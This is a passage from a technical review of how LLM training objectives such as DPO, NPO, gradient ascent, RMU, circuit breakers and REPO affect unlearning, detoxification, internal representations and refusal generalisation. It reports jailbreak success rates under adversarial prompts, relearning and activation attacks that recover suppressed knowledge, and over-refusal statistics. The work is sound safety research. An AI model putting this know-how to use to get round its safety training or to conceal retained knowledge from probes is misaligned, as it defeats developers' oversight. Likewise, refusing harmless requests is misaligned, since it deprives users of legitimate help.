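where the averages and the variance use the unsteered probabilities. There is no term proportional to α because the unsteered model's loss is already as low as it can be, so a small step in either direction makes it worse. If two tokens are equally likely and have M = 1 and M = −1, the loss rises by 0.005 at α = 0.1 and by 0.020 at α = 0.2. Doubling the strength quadruples the cost.

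Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for this pattern in real language models, using a million tokens of web text. In every model tested, the loss was lowest around zero strength and rose on both sides. It levelled off at very high strengths. The vector then outweighs the prompt's contribution, so the model makes the same prediction for every prompt, with most of the probability on a few tokens.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) seems to contradict this. It tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 chat models and found that some weak steering improved scores unrelated to the target concept. When the researchers reversed the vector, the gains disappeared or turned into losses, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

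Both findings can be true because they concern different measurements. The theorem is about average prediction loss on text like the training data, where the model starts at its best, but a chat model can still improve on a test of truthfulness or social bias. When the vector's coefficient α is near zero, the score on such a test can change by roughly aα − bα², where the slope a depends on what else the vector encodes. If a and b are positive, a weak push helps, a strong one hurts, and a push in the opposite direction hurts from the start.

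The disagreement matters little at the strengths that developers need. Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grew as the target concept became more visible, and that any activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also did more damage overall. The table gives results for English prompts on the 2-billion-parameter model. A judge model scored each quality from 0 to 2, and "good" responses are those that express the concept.

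| Method | Learns from | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | A description of the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of means | Good and bad responses | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| SSV, a trained vector | Good responses | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| RePS, a trained intervention | Preferences between responses | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| LoRA, small added weight matrices | Good responses | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

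RePS expressed the concept more strongly than SSV and did less damage, which favours a preference loss over training on good responses alone. The two methods may differ in other ways, though, so the preference loss may not be the cause. Plain difference of means did poorly, although it uses both good and bad responses. Its drop in relevance grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 on prompts in four other languages, so an English test alone would understate the damage.

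### Which loss terms prevent collapse

Whether an objective uses only bad examples or pairs them with good ones explains little about collapse. On the same bad examples, GA makes a model collapse far more easily than NPO does, because only NPO limits how strongly it pushes the model away from them. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that models trained with GA quickly lost utility at the 5% and 10% levels of TOFU, with or without a retain loss. Replacing GA with the inverted hinge loss, which limits the push by bounding the loss, largely preserved utility.

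The limit can also be placed on the weights instead of in the loss. Garg and colleagues, whose theorem on runaway weights appeared earlier, kept GA with a retain loss but passed the adapter weights in the feedforward layers through a sine function, which bounded them. This kept training stable in models of up to 8 billion parameters and preserved their utility. They report improvements of up to eleven orders of magnitude in the trade-off between forgetting and retaining. If that figure comes from forget quality, it is less impressive than it sounds, because forget quality is a p-value and can start out extremely small.

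In the harder TOFU tasks, neither NPO nor a retain loss was enough on its own. GA with a retain loss still produced gibberish, and NPO without one did not keep both forget quality and model utility acceptable when the model had to forget 10% of the data. NPO with a retain loss did, without training on good answers to replace the bad ones.

These terms prevent collapse but not every kind of damage. DPO's push weakens during training, yet in 2024 it taught models to feign ignorance even with a retain loss added. The contents of the retain set probably matter more for this problem than the form of the loss. Maini and colleagues suggest choosing retain examples close in meaning to the forget set, because neighbouring knowledge is lost first. A developer training a model to refuse questions about making poisons would then include ordinary chemistry questions, with their answers, in the retain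 set.

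## Which objective changes the model's internal representations?

A loss computed on activations usually changes a model's internal states more than a loss computed on output probabilities. Using pairs of good and bad outputs seems to matter less, since direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses them, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which doesn't, both make small changes spread across the network. A larger change doesn't guarantee that the model loses information about the unwanted text, which usually survived in the few tests that used probes.

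### What can change inside a model

Training can change a model's weights, the activations a given text produces, and what a linear probe can read from those activations. Researchers often compare the weights or activations with the original model's using cosine similarity. They measure what a probe can read by its accuracy on new examples.

These measures can give different results. If 4,000 neurons each shift an activation by 0.001 in the same direction, the total shift is 4, though no single weight has moved far. And if training shifts the activations for every text by the same vector, a newly trained probe can separate toxic from harmless text as well as before.

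A change in output shows that some weights have changed, but not by how much, or whether the activations have lost any information. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that two classifiers can give identical outputs while representing the same inputs differently. For example, doubling every activation in the last hidden layer and halving the output weights leaves the outputs unchanged. The output layer may also ignore part of the hidden state, so an activation whose output weights are all zero can still record whether an image belongs to a forgotten class.

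Yong and colleagues then made image classifiers forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For comparison, they trained ten networks from scratch without that class. They measured how similarly two networks represent the same images with centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ × ‖YYᵀ‖)

Each row of X contains the first network's activations on one image, Y contains the second network's activations on the same images, and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and sums the results. XXᵀ measures how similar the first network's activations are for each pair of images, and CKA compares these similarities with the second network's. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either network's activations doesn't change CKA, which has a maximum of 1.

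On images of the forgotten class, another retrained network had an average CKA of 0.800 with the ten references, and the original network had 0.580. After unlearning with SCRUB, the network classified none of these images correctly and kept 99% accuracy on the other classes. But its CKA was 0.517, so its representations were less like those of the retrained networks than the original's were. Two methods designed to act on representations reached about 0.63, only slightly more than the 0.603 of SSD, which Yong and colleagues class as output-oriented. The study doesn't compare paired losses with negative-only ones.

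### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced the effect of DPO through the feedforward layers of GPT-2 Medium. Each of these layers has 4,096 neurons. Neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines when it fires, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the model's running activations x. The layer as a whole adds

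Σᵢ φ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

where φ is the activation function. When x lines up with a neuron's key, the neuron fires strongly, and its value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

To find the neurons involved in toxicity, the researchers trained a probe that distinguished toxic comments from others with 94% accuracy. They then looked for value vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these promoted swear words, insults or sexual terms. Subtracting just one of these vectors from the last layer's activations cut the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305.

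The DPO data were 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the good answer was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the bad one was a continuation steered towards toxicity with the probe. After training on about 6,000 pairs, toxicity fell to 0.208, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Yet every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic value vectors were practically unchanged.

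High similarity is weak evidence on its own, because fine-tuning with a small learning rate rarely changes a weight vector's direction much, whichever loss it uses. Yet these small changes more than halved the toxicity. Lee and colleagues found that the toxic vectors were still there, but the toxic neurons fired less. Training had shifted the running activations so that they lined up less well with those neurons' keys.

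The shift came from many neurons in earlier layers, most of whose value vectors had moved in the opposite direction. This is possible because GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative output instead of zero, which reverses the sign of the value vector's contribution. If the activation is −0.1 and the value vector changes by −0.02 along some direction, the model's activations change by +0.002 along it. Thousands of such changes can add up to a noticeable shift.

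Lee and colleagues enlarged the key vectors of seven toxic neurons so that the neurons fired more strongly. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and perplexity hardly changed. The toxic vectors therefore still worked after DPO.

Researchers suspect that DPO makes small, widespread changes to the network because it penalises departures from the reference model. NPO compares the model with the same reference but uses no good answers. If this explanation is right, NPO should change the network in a similar way.

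### Why a few toxic neurons are not enough

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the effect came from toxic neurons firing less. They repeated the training on four models with the same pairs. Then, in each original model, they fixed the activations of chosen neurons at their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. This technique, *activation patching*, shows how much of DPO's effect those neurons can produce by themselves.

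| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | Share of the drop from 256 toxic neurons | Toxicity after patching all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons had the value vectors most closely aligned with the toxic direction. A stricter selection of only the neurons that clearly promoted toxic words accounted for 20% of the drop in GPT-2 and less than 2% in each of the other models.

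The last column refers to a much larger set. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by how far its value vector points in the toxic direction. DPO can therefore reduce toxicity by lowering the activation of a neuron that points towards toxicity or by raising that of a neuron that points away from it. Yang and colleagues also separated neurons by whether their activation was positive or negative before training, which gave four groups:

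| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change under DPO | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls further | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Each percentage is a group's share of the neurons that reduced toxicity, not its share of the reduction. Gemma and Mistral resemble Llama, with 20% to 30% of these neurons in each group. Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only the top row.

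Between 52% and 58% of all neurons reduced toxicity after DPO, and most of the rest increased it. The models became less toxic because the reductions outweighed the increases. Patching the four groups leaves out the neurons that increased toxicity, so it isn't surprising that patching reduced toxicity more than DPO itself in two models.

A more persuasive test, which used no activations from the DPO models, showed that tiny shifts across many neurons can reduce toxicity as much as DPO does. Yang and colleagues picked 55% of the neurons and moved each activation by 1% of its size, down for neurons that point towards toxicity and up for those that point away. This matched or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models, but it lowered text quality somewhat. In Llama, word overlap with real Wikipedia text fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

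Both studies treat toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another, so the division into four groups depends on simplifying toxicity to one direction.

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) later extended part of this account to NPO, using the same pairs to train GPT-2 and Gemma models. Under both DPO and NPO, activations changed most in neurons that pointed strongly towards or away from toxicity and least in neutral ones. Based on Lee and colleagues' suggestion about the reference model, we would expect a similar pattern even when training uses no good answers, as in NPO.

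### Gradient ascent and NPO push the same way

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain why gradient ascent (GA) and NPO should have similar internal effects. NPO's gradient for one bad answer is GA's gradient multiplied by the fading weight from earlier, here called w. The same holds for the gradient with respect to an internal activation, because both losses depend on that activation only through the log-probability of the bad answer. NPO therefore pushes the activation in the same direction as GA, with the size of the push multiplied by w.

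Over a whole dataset, NPO and GA match only approximately, because each example has its own weight w and the two methods therefore combine the same per-example gradients in different proportions. Xiao and colleagues replace w with its average, which is reasonable early in training, when all the weights are near 1. Later in training, the two methods can produce quite different models.

They didn't analyse DPO, but part of their argument applies to it. On the bad answer's own tokens, DPO pushes each activation in the same direction as GA, because the good answer's probability doesn't depend on those activations. On the prompt's tokens, both answers contribute to the gradient, so the good answer can change that direction. The good answer also changes the weight update, because the model uses the same weights to process both answers.

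### Two losses on activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) sets a target for the activations themselves. For each token of harmful text, its loss is

‖h − c·u‖²

where h is the current activation at a chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction and c sets the target's length. A retain loss keeps activations on ordinary text close to the originals. The gradient on harmful text is 2(h − c·u), so RMU pulls every harmful activation straight towards the same point, and the pull weakens as the activation gets closer.

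Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers use the angle between the new activation h and the original one, h₀:

max(0, h·h₀ / (‖h‖ × ‖h₀‖))

The fraction is the cosine similarity between h and h₀. It starts at 1 and reaches zero when h is at right angles to h₀. The loss is then zero, and it stays zero if h turns further away.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and starts at (3, 4). If RMU's target is (10, 0), its loss is zero only at that point. Circuit breakers only push the activation away from its original direction, so their loss is zero for any vector at least 90° from (3, 4), such as (4, −3) or (−4, 3).

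*MLP Breaking*, a related method that Xiao and colleagues tested, applies a similar loss to the outputs of feedforward layers:

max(0, h·h₀ / ‖h₀‖²)

This formula doesn't divide by the length of the activation h, so a model can lower the loss just by shrinking h. Halving h cuts this loss from 1 to 0.5, while the circuit-breaker loss stays at 1.

A method can move an activation without erasing information from it. If RMU sent all harmful text to a single point, a probe at that layer could no longer distinguish one hazardous subject from another. But a probe could separate harmful text from ordinary text more easily than before, because all the harmful text would be in one unusual place. With circuit breakers, the activations for two harmful texts can turn in different directions and remain distinguishable. Whether a method has erased something therefore depends on which information the probe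 is trained to detect.

Xiao and colleagues found that losses on outputs and losses on activations change a model's activations in similar ways. Activations vary much more along some directions than others. Their theory predicts that the squared distance training moves activations along a direction is roughly proportional to the original variance along it. Activations would typically move 10 times as far along a direction with 100 times the variance. In Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained to forget material on computer security, GA, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking all concentrated their changes in a few high-variance directions. Further training tends to reverse changes in these directions first, which may help explain why suppressed knowledge often returns.

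The theory assumes small updates and treats RMU's target as minor noise, which may not hold when c is large. The measurements don't depend on those assumptions, and they suggest that applying a loss to activations isn't enough to make a model change in new directions. When Xiao and colleagues removed the highest-variance directions from the activations before computing the loss, more of the change occurred in the remaining directions.

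### Making toxic text look like harmless text

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues apply a paired loss to activations in a method called representation erasure-based preference optimization (REPO). Each prompt has a toxic and a nontoxic continuation. A small second network, the *discriminator*, sees the activation at one token and guesses which kind of continuation it came from. The discriminator trains to guess correctly, while the language model trains to make it fail, by minimising

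α × retain loss − (1 − α) × discriminator loss

The retain loss is the KL divergence from the original model on the nontoxic text, and α balances it against the rest of the objective. Because the retain loss limits change on the nontoxic text, most of the change in activations should be on the toxic text. RMU moves the activations for harmful text towards an arbitrary point, whereas REPO moves them towards the activations for a good answer.

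With GPT-2 Small, REPO reduced toxicity on the dataset's toxic examples to 0.096, compared with 0.139 for NPO, 0.151 for DPO and 0.153 for RMU. Perplexity on the toxic continuations rose from 18.1 to 70.8, while perplexity on the nontoxic ones changed little.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues then measured how far each token's activations had moved in each layer, using one minus their cosine similarity to the original model's activations. On a sample toxic continuation, DPO and NPO made small changes across many tokens and layers. REPO, RMU and circuit breakers mostly changed the later layers. REPO's changes were concentrated on the toxic words, those from circuit breakers covered whole layers, and RMU's were scattered.

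These maps come from a sample prompt in a very small model. REPO also changed the weights more than the other methods, so some of its larger effect on activations may come from stronger training. Its discriminator is attached to the last block of the network, where one would expect its loss to have a large effect. A larger internal change also did not always produce a better model. In GPT-2 Medium, RMU left toxicity at 0.215 on the paired dataset, while DPO and NPO reduced it to about 0.14.

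REPO's precision came at least partly from applying its discriminator to each token separately. When the researchers instead averaged activations over short segments before passing them to the discriminator, the changes spread across many tokens and the method worked less well, even with the same training pairs.

The bad examples also contributed. Training GPT-2 Small only to predict the nontoxic text reduced toxicity from 0.282 to 0.237 but raised perplexity on ordinary text from 28.0 to 45.8, compared with 28.2 under REPO. But training only on nontoxic text also lacked REPO's KL term, which may account for much of the difference in perplexity.

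### What probes still find

A model that fools the discriminator used in training may still hold the information in another direction, where a new probe could find it. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used a probe for memorised text to look for what remains after unlearning. They trained the probe to tell several memorised passages from paraphrases that the model had not memorised, then tested it on a passage left out of the probe's training. To pass this test, the probe has to detect a general sign of memorisation instead of the words of one passage.

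The table shows the results for Pythia-70M. Recall is the log-probability per token of the memorised text.

| Training | Fall in recall | Perplexity on other text | Probe accuracy, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 | 0.929 |
| GA | 62.22 | 10,199 | 0.929 |
| NPO | 18.99 | 491 | 0.929 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 285 | 0.857 |
| Supervised "I don't know" | 1.05 | 241 | 0.929 |
| Probe-geometry alignment | 3.25 | 216 | 1.000 |

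GA almost destroyed the model without lowering the probe's accuracy. RMU lowered the accuracy slightly, but only by one case in fourteen, and it barely reduced recall. The pool of passages was also small. When the labels were randomly reassigned, the 95th percentile of a related statistic, the best accuracy across several layers, was 0.929. The table therefore gives little evidence about which method erased more.

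Rupa and Andy also tested five unlearning methods on a small transformer that had memorised one sentence. Four stopped the model from reciting it, but the probe scored 1.000 after all five. This result may also be weaker evidence than it seems, since a probe for a single passage can score 1.000 just by recognising the passage's words.

Rupa and Andy got better evidence from a version with nine memorised sentences. They trained a model that had memorised the sentences to imitate the outputs of a teacher model that never had. The trained model stopped reciting the sentences and predicted other text about as well as the teacher. The probe still scored 0.922 on it, compared with at most 0.661 on the teacher. This is a practical case of what Yong and colleagues proved.

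A probe may detect information that has little effect on what the model writes. Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from one layer of Pythia-70M. At that layer, the probe's advantage over a control comparison between two paraphrases fell from 0.643 to 0.161. The model still recited the passages, and the log-probability per token fell by at most 0.116. The probe therefore detected information largely separate from what produced the text.

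The last row of the table shows how easily a probe score can mislead. Probe-geometry alignment is a paired loss on activations. For a memorised passage and its control, it penalises

(ŵ·(h_memorised − h_control))²

where ŵ is the direction that the probe currently reads. After training, a new probe got every passage at the last layer wrong, for an accuracy of zero. That can look like complete erasure, but reversing each of its answers gives 100%. Chance is 50%, so the researchers report whichever is higher, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy. A variant that aligned the average activation over all tokens did bring a new linear probe down to 0.548 at one middle layer. The best nonlinear classifier there still scored 0.789.

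### Unlearned concepts in larger models

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, compared objectives in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took questions about a subject such as Harry Potter and replaced the identifying names. They then subtracted the activations on the altered question from those on the original to get a difference vector, much like a steering vector. The vectors from different questions should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

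The researchers checked this on ten models, comparing Harry Potter with the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. In every model, the vectors scattered more for the invented authors. The average difference was 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Peleg and colleagues tried to remove knowledge about Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare using GA, DPO, NPO with and without a KL retain loss, and RMU. In Llama 3 8B, GA reduced the overlap with the original answers to zero but hardly changed the scatter. They conclude that GA and DPO leave the geometry of a concept largely intact, and that RMU disturbs it more without erasing it.

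Their DPO used text to be forgotten as the rejected example and unrelated text to be kept as the preferred one, so it didn't contrast two answers to the same prompt. Such a contrast could have changed the activations differently.

Scatter is also an imperfect measure of safety. It was harder to make models with more scattered vectors recall the subject by putting examples in the prompt (a rank correlation of −0.51). But an attack that adds a vector to the activations tended to work better on models whose vectors were more dispersed by a related measure (+0.48). GA was the only method that consistently reduced that attack's success to near chance in all three models, even though it had left the geometry largely intact.

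### Does the layer matter more than the pairs?

The comparisons of activations after training can be arranged by where the loss acts and which examples it uses:

| Loss acts on | Bad examples only | Good and bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | GA: concept geometry largely intact. NPO: small changes across many tokens and layers | DPO: concept geometry largely intact, with small changes across many tokens and layers |
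| Activations | RMU and circuit breakers: larger changes, mostly in later layers | REPO: larger changes in later layers, concentrated on toxic words |

The two cells in the top row of the table are nearly the same, but the rows differ, so where a loss acts predicts the size and location of the change better than whether it uses pairs. The evidence is thin because no study in the table matched the methods for how strongly they suppressed the bad output. The layer also doesn't predict everything, since Xiao and colleagues found changes in the same high-variance directions under both kinds of loss.

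Pairing bad outputs with good ones may matter more when the loss acts on activations. The good example then provides a specific target for the harmful text's activations, and the loss can directly remove the difference between the two sets of activations. REPO and probe-geometry alignment both do this. But REPO also differs from RMU and circuit breakers in its discriminator and retain loss, so its advantage can't be attributed to the pairs alone.

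## Which objective carries over to harms absent from training?

Negative-only and paired objectives can both carry over to harmful requests that were absent from training. In the most direct test so far, the outcome depended more on how strongly training suppressed harmful answers than on whether it compared them with good ones. Strong suppression often also increased the model's refusals of harmless requests.

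### A hundred questions to train on, a hundred to test

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, randomly split 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, into 100 for training and 100 for testing. GPT-4o wrote a refusal to each training request, and an uncensored version of Llama 3 wrote a harmful answer. The retain set was 1,000 ordinary conversations.

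They then fine-tuned the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in six ways. Refusal training used only the refusals. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used the pairs, once with a large β and once with a small one. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) and circuit breakers changed the activations on the harmful answers. Safe Unlearning combined refusal training with a penalty, modelled on negative preference optimization (NPO), on the harmful answer. All six included a retain loss.

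Safe Unlearning and DPO therefore trained on the same text, but only DPO compared the two answers. This is close to the matched comparison proposed earlier, but it has no run that uses NPO without refusals, and it tests only a few training strengths.

The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to an unseen request combined with hand-written adversarial prompts. None of the ten prompts was used in training. Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless but harmful-sounding questions that the model refused. All figures are percentages.

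| Training | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, over-refusal | Mistral, harmful answers | Mistral, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set only | 67.8 | 4.0 | 74.2 | 2.8 |
| Refusals only | 54.3 | 4.4 | 27.3 | 5.6 |
| DPO, large β | 24.1 | 8.8 | 7.7 | 17.6 |
| DPO, small β | 0.2 | 35.6 | 0.4 | 24.4 |
| RMU | 0.5 | 11.6 | 14.6 | 2.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8 | 29.6 | 1.7 | 7.2 |

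For every method and both models, the rate of harmful answers to unseen requests was within five percentage points of the rate for training requests. Even after refusal training, Llama gave harmful answers to 54.3% of unseen requests and 56.0% of training requests. The methods therefore differed mainly in how well they protected against adversarial prompts, and much less in how well they generalized to new requests. Without an adversarial prompt, every method except refusal training kept the rate of harmful answers to unseen requests at 2% or less.

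Because the split was random, both halves probably contain requests about the same broad kinds of harm. The experiment therefore tests generalization to new questions more than to new kinds of harm.

Safe Unlearning also worked on three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. After this training, the models gave harmful answers to 0.2% to 0.6% of the unseen requests under the hand-written prompts, compared with 23% to 40% after refusal training. Zhang and colleagues did not run DPO on these models.

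### How far training pushes the harmful answer down

DPO with a small β did as well on unseen requests as Safe Unlearning, so comparing answers in pairs didn't prevent transfer. Changing β made far more difference, cutting Llama's rate from 24.1% to 0.2% with the same loss and data.

β determines how soon DPO's push on a pair fades. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier example, the log-probability gap has to grow by 40 before the push is nearly gone. With β = 1, it has to grow by only 4. If all of that growth came from a 100-token harmful answer, each token would lose about a third of its probability in the first case and about 4% in the second.

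Llama's perplexity on harmful answers to the unseen requests was 1.7 after training on the retain set alone, 2.2 after DPO with a large β and about 855,000 after DPO with a small β. The last two figures correspond to average token probabilities of about 45% and one in a million. The same uncensored model wrote these answers and the harmful answers in the training data, so some of the increase may come from Llama learning to avoid that model's style.

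Perplexity alone doesn't explain how many harmful answers remain after training. On Mistral, RMU raised perplexity to 4,580 and DPO with a large β raised it only to 40, yet RMU left twice as many harmful answers. Unlike RMU, DPO had also taught the model to refuse instead.

Safe Unlearning also depends on its other two losses. Without the loss on refusals, both models answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition. Without the retain loss, Llama's conversation score on MT-Bench fell from 6.78 to 3.23, although its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only about one point. This ablation measured output quality, not the rate of harmful answers, so it doesn't show how well the NPO loss alone would transfer.

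### Two comparisons that disagree

In *SafeLLM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on one collection of harmful requests and tested them on questions from two others. Under adversarial prompts, Vicuna 7B gave harmful answers to 66.1% of the first test set after refusal training, 21.9% after DPO and 6.9% after Safe Unlearning. On the second set, the figures were 48.8%, 11.7% and 6.7%.

The order matches the earlier experiment if DPO is run with a large β. But weak suppression can't fully explain why DPO did worse here. On the first test set, DPO raised the perplexity of harmful answers to about 870,000, as high as in the strong run on Llama. On the second, it raised perplexity to only 270, yet the model gave fewer harmful answers.

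Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, found the opposite order. They compared gradient ascent (GA) on 40,000 harmful examples with DPO on 40,000 pairs, using medical questions and answers as the retain set for both. They also tested SKU, a form of the task-vector negation described earlier. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on one of their two sets of adversarial prompts.

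| Model | Medical data only | GA | DPO | SKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6 | 21.0 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.3 | 25.5 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 39.2 | 22.5 | 20.8 | 6.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.9 | 42.1 | 28.6 | 7.0 |

Without adversarial prompts, GA left no harmful answers in any of the four models, and DPO left at most 2.8%. GA therefore worked on new questions, but it often failed when they were placed inside an adversarial prompt. The training set had 40,000 examples, so probably few of the harms in the test were entirely new.

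Safe Unlearning trained on refusals and GA did not, which may be why Safe Unlearning did better than DPO and GA did worse. The methods also differ in that Sasaki and colleagues added a check after GA, which replaced the output with a fixed refusal if the model's predictions were close to uniform. The GA results therefore also depend on how well this check worked under adversarial prompts.

SKU, which also uses only bad examples, beat GA on every model and DPO on both OLMo models. However, its scores for summarising medical questions were roughly half of GA's.

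### Why suppressing one harm affects another

Training against one harmful answer changes the weights that produce all the others. For a small step of size η, the log-probability of an unseen answer changes by about

−ηw (g_bad · g_unseen)

where w is the weight that the loss gives to the training example, and the two g's are the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities. The same kind of inner product could pull down the good answer under DPO, but here a positive one has the side effect that the developer wants.

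Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why harmful answers might overlap in this way. The first is that the model represents them similarly. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama's last-layer hidden states, answers to different harmful requests grouped together, away from answers to harmless ones. Adversarial prompts moved the representations of the questions into new groups, but the harmful answers they elicited resembled each other. This would explain why refusal training, which teaches the model to recognise questions, is easier to get around.

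The second reason is that answers about unrelated crimes often open with the same phrases and contain some of the same steps. After Safe Unlearning, the probability of one such opening in the answer to an unseen request fell from 23% to practically zero. The probability of "Here" at the start of an answer about business etiquette in Japan stayed at 93%, so the model could still produce the phrase.

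The plot and the examples fit this explanation without proving it. It does correctly predict where transfer is weak, which is where harmful answers have little in common. One such case is a persuasive article for a false historical claim, since there are countless ways to argue for it. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the Llama model trained with Safe Unlearning using 240 questions from 16 risk categories, and most failures were of two kinds:

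- implicit harms, such as a request to sort people's profiles by nationality, where the output can be biased without containing any dangerous knowledge;
- harms that depend on policy or intent, such as instructions for a chemical sprayer, which a farmer and an attacker might both want.

They ran this test on Safe Unlearning only, so it can't show whether DPO copes better with such harms.

### Over-refusal as the price of transfer

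The same inner product can lower the probability of a helpful answer to a harmless question if that answer resembles the harmful ones. Over-refusal on Llama rose from 4.0% to 29.6% with Safe Unlearning and to 35.6% with small-β DPO. This effect hardly shows up in tests of general knowledge, and none of the six methods changed MMLU accuracy by more than 1.6 points.

Refusals alone don't seem to be the cause, because refusal training used the same ones and raised the rate to only 4.4%. The models also hadn't lost the knowledge they needed. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions on subjects close to the suppressed answers, such as how a city's water supply works. After Safe Unlearning, Llama still answered 97% of them usefully and Mistral 99%. The damage was much greater on the over-refusal test, which uses questions that sound harmful, than on these questions, which were related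 to the harmful ones in content.

Methods that transfer about equally well to unseen harms can differ in over-refusal, or how often they refuse harmless requests. On Mistral, Safe Unlearning and small-β DPO both left fewer than 2% harmful answers, but over-refusal was 7.2% with Safe Unlearning and 24.4% with small-β DPO. On Llama, circuit breakers had the best combination, with 3.9% harmful answers and 5.2% over-refusal. But circuit breakers also answered harmful requests with nonsense more often than Safe Unlearning did, and any nonsense in reply to harmless requests might not be counted as over-refusal.

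A developer can reduce over-refusal by including in the retain set harmless questions that sound harmful, as the original circuit-breaker experiments did. Zhang and colleagues did not include any, so their figures probably overstate how much over-refusal a careful developer would have to accept.

### The case that DPO generalises poorly

Zhao, Cai and colleagues argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (ICML 2025) that DPO is a poor way to teach refusal. One reason is that its push towards refusal can fade almost to nothing while the refusal is still unlikely.

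Their other reason is that DPO has no term that keeps the probability of answers outside the pair low. A training step may therefore accidentally make another harmful answer more likely, as training on "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" in the earlier example.

They propose training on two objectives at once, refusal training and NPO, in a method called DOOR. For a single token, its update is

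(gradient of good logit) − w × (gradient of bad logit) − (1 − w) × (average gradient of all logits)

where the average uses the model's current probabilities and w is NPO's fading weight, which starts at 1. The last term pushes down every logit, including those of tokens that appear nowhere in the data. It is zero at the first step and grows as w shrinks, until only ordinary training on the refusal remains. A widening gap therefore doesn't switch off the push towards the refusal, as it does in DPO.

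DOOR also trains the model to stop and refuse after the first few tokens of a harmful answer. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". The table shows results, in percentages, for Llama 3 8B on HarmBench, which was not part of the training data. GCG and AutoDAN are automated attacks.

| Training | Harmful answers, GCG | Harmful answers, AutoDAN | Refusals on XSTest |
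|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 19.8 | 40.9 |
| Refusals only | 14.3 | 13.6 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 13.3 | 13.8 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 9.3 | 9.5 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 4.5 | 0.0 | 40.4 |

DOOR beat DPO by about four points on both attacks, without DPO's rise in refusals. But DPO did no worse than refusal training, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that DPO generalises especially badly. DPO did do worse when the model had to begin its answer with a harmful opening, giving harmful answers in 21.0% of cases, compared with 7.1% for refusal training and 5.5% for DOOR. Refusal training and DOOR both included examples of that kind, so this test measures how their models handle a familiar situation more than how they handle new harms.

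The circuit-breaker model had the lowest rates in the table. But other researchers trained it on their own data and released it, so the comparison is not controlled.

These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues used a β of 0.5 throughout, and a smaller value would have made DPO's training signal last longer. Both studies support combining refusals with a penalty on the harmful answer. In Wang and colleagues' earlier analysis, the negative half of DPO's objective also drove late changes on unfamiliar prompts.

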